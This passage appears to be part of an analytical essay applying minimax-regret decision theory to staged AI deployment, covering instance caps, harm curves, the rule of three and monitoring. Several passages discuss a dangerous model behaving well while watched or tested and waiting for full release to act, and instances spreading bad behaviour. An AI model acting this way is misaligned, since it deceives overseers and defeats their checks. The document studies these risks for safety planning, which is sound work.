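| Convex (steeper as z rises) | z² | 28% | 0.72 | 0.09 |
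| Threshold at 40% | 0 below 0.4, then 1 | just under 40% | just over 0.6 | 0 |

Shelving the model has a regret of 1, so releasing it at the best share lowers regret by an amount equal to that share. The reduction is 0.28 with the z² curve, nearly three times as large as with proportional harm, and about 0.0001 with the steeper saturating curve.

The last column shows the maximum regret if a developer wrongly assumes that harm is proportional and releases the model to a tenth of users. The developer expects a maximum regret of 0.9, but under a saturating curve it could be 5.7 or 9. If the curve is really z², the mistake increases regret much less. The developer withholds a safe model from more people than necessary, which raises the maximum regret from 0.72 to 0.9.

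### A fixed number of instances

Under saturating harm, the minimax-regret rule still gives a fraction, but the fraction shrinks as the possible deployment grows. When pN is large, the best share is so small that 1 − z is almost 1. The condition for the best share is then roughly

1 = 9(1 − e^(−np))

where n is the number of instances running. The chance of catastrophe must therefore be one in nine, which makes np equal to the natural logarithm of 9/8, or about 0.118. So the best number of instances is about 0.12/p, whatever the size of the market.

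If p is one in a million, the planner runs about 116,000 instances when full deployment would mean 10 million, and about 118,000 when it would mean a billion. But a developer who set a limit of 1.16 per cent of full deployment and then grew a hundredfold would run 11.6 million instances, and a dangerous model would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

A regulator could cap the number directly. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, proposed that the US Food and Drug Administration grant limited-term licences to sell up to a fixed quantity of a drug while it is still in trials. He was thinking of harms to individual patients, but such a cap suits saturating harm even better, because the safe quantity barely depends on how many people want the product.

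The number 0.12/p applies only to the period that p covers. If p is a yearly rate, running that many instances of a dangerous model carries an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first year and 69 per cent over ten years. A developer who expects to run the model for ten years has to spread the same allowance over all ten.

Such a small release may not be worth making at all. At pN = 1,000, the planner accepts an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe if the model is dangerous, in return for about 0.012 per cent of the full benefit if it is safe. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, states that the minimax-regret allocation "always is fractional absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations". Here even a small fixed cost can rule out a fractional release, because shelving the new model is better if running two models side by side costs more than about 0.01 per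 cent of the full benefit.

The odd bargain arises because the calculation uses average harm, which counts a one in nine chance of losing 9 the same as a certain loss of 1. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, suggest averaging the square of regret instead, so that large losses count for more. They were concerned with the luck of drawing a bad sample, but the idea can also be applied to the luck of whether a catastrophe happens. The planner then sets 81 times the chance of catastrophe equal to (1 − z)², which reduces the acceptable chance from one in nine to about one in 81. With p at one in a million, the number of instances falls from about 118,000 to about 12,400.

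Squaring the regrets would make no difference if a tenth of the use were certain to bring a tenth of the harm. Both regrets would be 0.9, so their squares would be equal. Squaring therefore makes a planner more cautious about risking catastrophe without changing the share for steady, predictable harm.

Making each instance safer can do more than adjusting the share. Under steep saturating harm, cutting p to a tenth lets the planner run about ten times as many instances. If full deployment is 10 million instances and p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the best share rises from 1.16 per cent to 92 per cent. Restricting permissions or monitoring instances more closely could reduce p, though nobody knows by how much.

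### Planners who use a probability

A planner who maximises expected welfare needs q, the probability that the model's goals are dangerous. Expected welfare at share z is

(1 − q)z − 9q × h(z)

Under saturating harm, each extra instance adds the same benefit if the model is safe, but less harm than the one before if it is dangerous, so the best choice is always full release or none. Suppose q is 5 per cent and pN is 10. The expected value is 0 if the model is shelved and 0.5 if it is released to everyone. Releasing it to a tenth has an expected value of −0.19, because this carries well over half the risk of full release for a tenth of the benefit. The worst choice is a share of about 16 per cent.

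Under convex harm, each extra instance adds more harm than the one before, so the planner may stop part of the way. With the z² curve, the best share is (1 − q)/(18q), or full release if that comes to more than 1. The choices for different values of q are:

| Chance that goals are dangerous | Proportional | Saturating, pN = 10 | Convex, z² | Threshold at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
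| 8% | 100% | 100% | 64% | just under 40% |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 22% | just under 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 6% | just under 40% |

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes the same pattern when social welfare is a curved function of the average outcome. A planner who maximizes expected welfare gives everyone the same treatment if that function is convex, but may divide people between treatments if it has concave parts. A saturating harm curve makes expected welfare convex in the share, and the z² curve makes it concave.

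So minimax-regret and expected-welfare planners disagree most under saturating harm. The minimax-regret planner makes a very small release, while the expected-welfare planner makes either none or a full one. Neither would choose a share of one tenth at pN = 10.

### When the curve itself is unknown

A developer who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will rarely know the exact shape of its harm curve. In decision theory, the states of nature must cover everything relevant that the planner is unsure of, which Manski notes can include the welfare function itself. The developer can therefore list "dangerous with proportional harm" and "dangerous with saturating harm" as separate states.

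At each share, the largest regret from releasing a dangerous model comes from whichever listed curve is highest there, so the minimax-regret share is the smallest of the best shares for the individual curves. If the list contains the proportional and z² curves, that share is 10 per cent. Adding the saturating curve with pN = 10 lowers it to 1.16 per cent, and adding full harm from the first instance lowers it to zero. If the developer knows only that harm has a threshold between 10 and 60 per cent, the best share is just under 10 per cent.

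Not knowing p has a similar effect. Suppose full deployment means 10 million instances and p could be from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The best share is 92 per cent at the lowest value of p and 0.12 per cent at the highest. A minimax-regret planner who cannot narrow the range has to choose 0.12 per cent.

One pessimistic entry can therefore determine the choice of share, however unlikely it seems. Critics could reasonably object that somebody can always imagine a steeper curve. Manski answers that a list of states is subjective but should not be arbitrary, and that planners should build it from plausible theory and careful evidence. For an AI model, that means explaining specifically how a single instance could cause a catastrophe with the access it has. If nobody can do so, the developer has some reason to drop the steepest curves.

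The developer could also assign probabilities to the harm curves without assigning a probability to the model being dangerous. Manski mentions this kind of middle position, in which the planner has only partial beliefs about how likely the states are. Suppose the developer thinks that, if the model is dangerous, there is a 90 per cent chance that harm is proportional and a 10 per cent chance that it is saturating with pN = 10. Averaging the two curves with these weights gives a best share of 6.3 per cent. With even odds, the best share is 2.2 per cent.

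Changing what the model can do may be more reliable than estimating these odds. If the developer removed every permission that would let one instance cause a catastrophe, the saturating curve could be ruled out. If only the proportional curve remained, the best share would return to 10 per cent.

### Raising the share in stages

Developers often give a model to a few users first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Manski's version of this is the *adaptive minimax-regret rule*. In each period, the planner updates the best and worst cases using what has happened so far, then reapplies the ordinary minimax-regret formula.

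In his 2009 paper, Manski applies the rule to the school district's summer programme. Without it, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades. A new group of pupils arrives every year, and the district follows the earlier groups as they go through high school:

| Years since the programme began | Latest completion rate with the programme | Possible average | Share of new pupils in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
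| 0 | – | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 3.1 | 100% |

After one year, the district knows that 90 per cent of the first group on the programme completed a grade. That adds 0.9 to the group's average, and the other three years can add between 0 and 3, so the range is 0.9 to 3.9. The formula now gives a share of (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40 per cent. Each year of results narrows the range, until the district knows that the programme is better and gives it to everyone.

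The share can fall even after good news. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski imagines a new drug for a disease. Patients on the old treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. The new drug initially goes to 30 per cent of patients. In the first year, 10 per cent of them die, compared with 20 per cent on the old treatment, yet the share falls to 28 per cent. This is because the deaths rule out the best case, in which everyone survives, and that slightly outweighs the improvement in the worst case. The share then rises to 35, 50, 98 and finally 100 per cent.

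Learning can also be slow. In another of his examples, a treatment for a chronic disease turns out not to be worth its cost. The planner learns this only in year 18, after giving the treatment to between 30 and 74 per cent of each year's new patients.

The rule minimises each group's maximum regret, given what the planner knows at the time. No group has to accept a worse choice so that later groups can learn from it. But Manski cautions that the rule may not minimise the maximum regret over all the groups together. When he wrote the paper, nobody had worked out which rule would do so.

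Suppose the first stage of an AI model's deployment could rule out any loss worse than 4. The worst case would rise from −9 to −4, and the best share from a tenth to a fifth. If a later stage ruled out any loss worse than 1, the best share would rise to half.

But a dangerous model might behave well throughout the first stage, so a year without incidents would not rule out danger. The worst case would still be −9, and the formula would still give a tenth, no matter how many years passed without incidents. A developer who moves on to half the users must be assuming something else, such as that a dangerous model would have revealed itself by now.

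Manski notes that the adaptive rule assumes each new group responds to the treatment as earlier ones did. Interaction can break that assumption, so staged release of an AI system works best when harm appears at small scale, can be reversed, and predicts what will happen at large scale.

### What a clean stage rules out

Surgeons face a similar problem when they have performed a new operation many times without a serious complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that one may still occur, and recommended a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/n.

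The formula comes from asking how high the rate could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. If each case has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, that means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n runs produce no serious failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is very close to 3/n when p is small. After 10,000 clean runs of an AI model, the rate could be as high as 0.0003 at that confidence level, which would produce about 3,000 failures in 10 million runs. The true rate may well be much lower, or zero, but the clean runs are not enough to establish that.

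The same reasoning applies to a clean stage at any share. If a model runs at a tenth of full deployment for a year without a failure, the upper limit for a year at full deployment is 30 failures. After a clean year at half of full deployment, the limit is six. These limits do not depend on how many instances the developer could run.

Whether 30 failures matter depends on the harm. If each one deletes a file that somebody can restore, the developer has learned that full release is probably safe enough. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, an expected 30 failures would make one almost certain, and even an expected six would mean a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one. To lower the upper limit to one failure in 10 million runs, a developer would first need 30 million clean runs, three times as many as it wanted to make safe.

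The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true for copies of one model. With a correlation of only 0.001 between runs, 10,000 runs give about as much information as 900 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to roughly 0.0033, or 33,000 failures in 10 million runs.

A developer can learn more by looking for near misses, using the method Jones and colleagues developed to estimate how likely each request is to produce bad behaviour. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They note that data from a small beta release could partly correct for differences between test requests and real ones, but not for later changes in what people ask.

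Near misses help most when the bad behaviour varies by chance from one answer to the next. They help much less if a model is deliberately waiting for the right opportunity, since its chance of misbehaving may be practically zero until then.

### Harm that a small release would not show

A threshold can make every early stage look safe. Suppose harm begins at 40 per cent of full deployment and the developer doubles the share each time, from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent. A dangerous model causes no harm in the first two stages, like a safe one, and causes the full harm in the third. Smaller steps would not give a warning either, because the model causes no harm even at 39 per cent.

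When harm is convex, a small release gives some warning, but it can make a full release look less harmful than it is. With the z² curve, a dangerous model released to a tenth of users does 1 per cent of the worst harm, or 0.09. A developer who assumed harm was proportional would expect a full release to do 0.9, when it would actually do 9.

Failed attempts may appear before the harm does. In the earlier example of a harm that needed ten instances, an average of about two would take part in an attempt at a tenth of full deployment, although the chance of the harm was only 0.004 per cent. A monitor that recognised those attempts could warn the developer long before enough instances were running to make the harm likely. But the warning helps only if somebody understands it, and the people who dealt with OpenAI's crashed software store did not understand theirs.

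A model may also behave well because it suspects a test, as the newer Claude models may have done in UK AISI's 2026 simulations. A staged release avoids part of this problem because its users and tasks are real. However, a model with internet access could read that its developer plans to expand the release next month, and might wait until then to act if it wanted the best chance of success. A stage without incidents is therefore much weaker evidence against dangerous models that would wait than against those that would act early.

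### Learning by using and learning by waiting

A developer can learn about a model from its deployment, or from research while the model stays in limited use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse this choice for a technology that nobody can scale back. Scaling it up provides information but risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and may also care less about harm to society or gain more if the technology succeeds. The regulator sets a cap on how far the company can scale up by each date and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

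Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and whatever its preferences, within the range they allow. The company can't exceed the limit, and if it chooses to go slower, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy gives the same guarantee and remains worth following at every later point.

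Their result does not determine how fast to release a particular model. The regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and an estimate of how much harm it does at each scale, and an AI developer may lack both. The guarantee holds when the regulator doesn't know the company's information and preferences, but not when the regulator has the wrong harm curve.

An invented example shows what is at stake in choosing between use and waiting. Suppose a model is dangerous and pN is 10 per year. The developer plans to release it to 1 per cent of users for a year, then to 10 per cent for a year, then to everyone. At the end of each of the first two years, researchers have an even chance of having discovered the danger, in which case the developer withdraws the model. The risk of catastrophe within three years is:

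| Plan | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full release at once | almost 100% |
| 1%, then 10%, then full release | 46% |
| Two years of research, then full release | 25% |

The staged plan is much safer than immediate release, but waiting is safer still because the early stages carry risk. If the model is safe, the staged plan provides 11 per cent of one year's full benefit, which waiting would give up.

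The comparison changes if deployment helps researchers find the danger. If evidence from real use raises their chance of finding it each year from 50 to 80 per cent, the risk under the staged plan falls to 22 per cent, slightly below the risk from waiting. The choice therefore depends on how much early use reveals that researchers would not find in the laboratory. It can probably reveal a great deal about bugs and bad advice, but it may reveal almost nothing about a model that would cause harm only after full release.

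### Why stages can still help

A developer could accept all these limits and still prefer stages to a single full release, because slower expansion gives other people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a dangerous technology that can become safe as people develop countermeasures, which may be harder to develop at larger scale. For AI, the extra time could let companies patch vulnerable software, improve their monitoring or write procedures for shutting agents down.

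Raising the share in stages also helps developers find ordinary faults. If a model gives harmful medical advice once in 1,000 conversations, a first stage of 10,000 conversations will produce about ten cases, and the developer can correct the fault before millions of people encounter it. A dangerous model may also act too early or clumsily, and a small first stage gives its developer a chance to catch it while fewer instances are running.

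Limiting the number of instances can also stop bad behaviour from spreading between them. In the earlier example, an outbreak could take hold only when more than 5,000 instances were running. Unlike a hidden plan, the approach to this threshold can be measured, because the average number of instances to which each affected instance spreads the behaviour would rise from 0.4 with 2,000 running to 0.8 with 4,000. A developer who tracked that average could stop expanding, or separate the instances, before it reached 1.

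Each stage has to last long enough to bring these benefits. A developer could collect the same number of instance-days by running 10,000 instances for a year or 3.65 million for one day. The rule of three gives the same bound for both, but a single day leaves no time for slow harms to appear, for researchers to study the incidents, or for anyone outside the company to respond.
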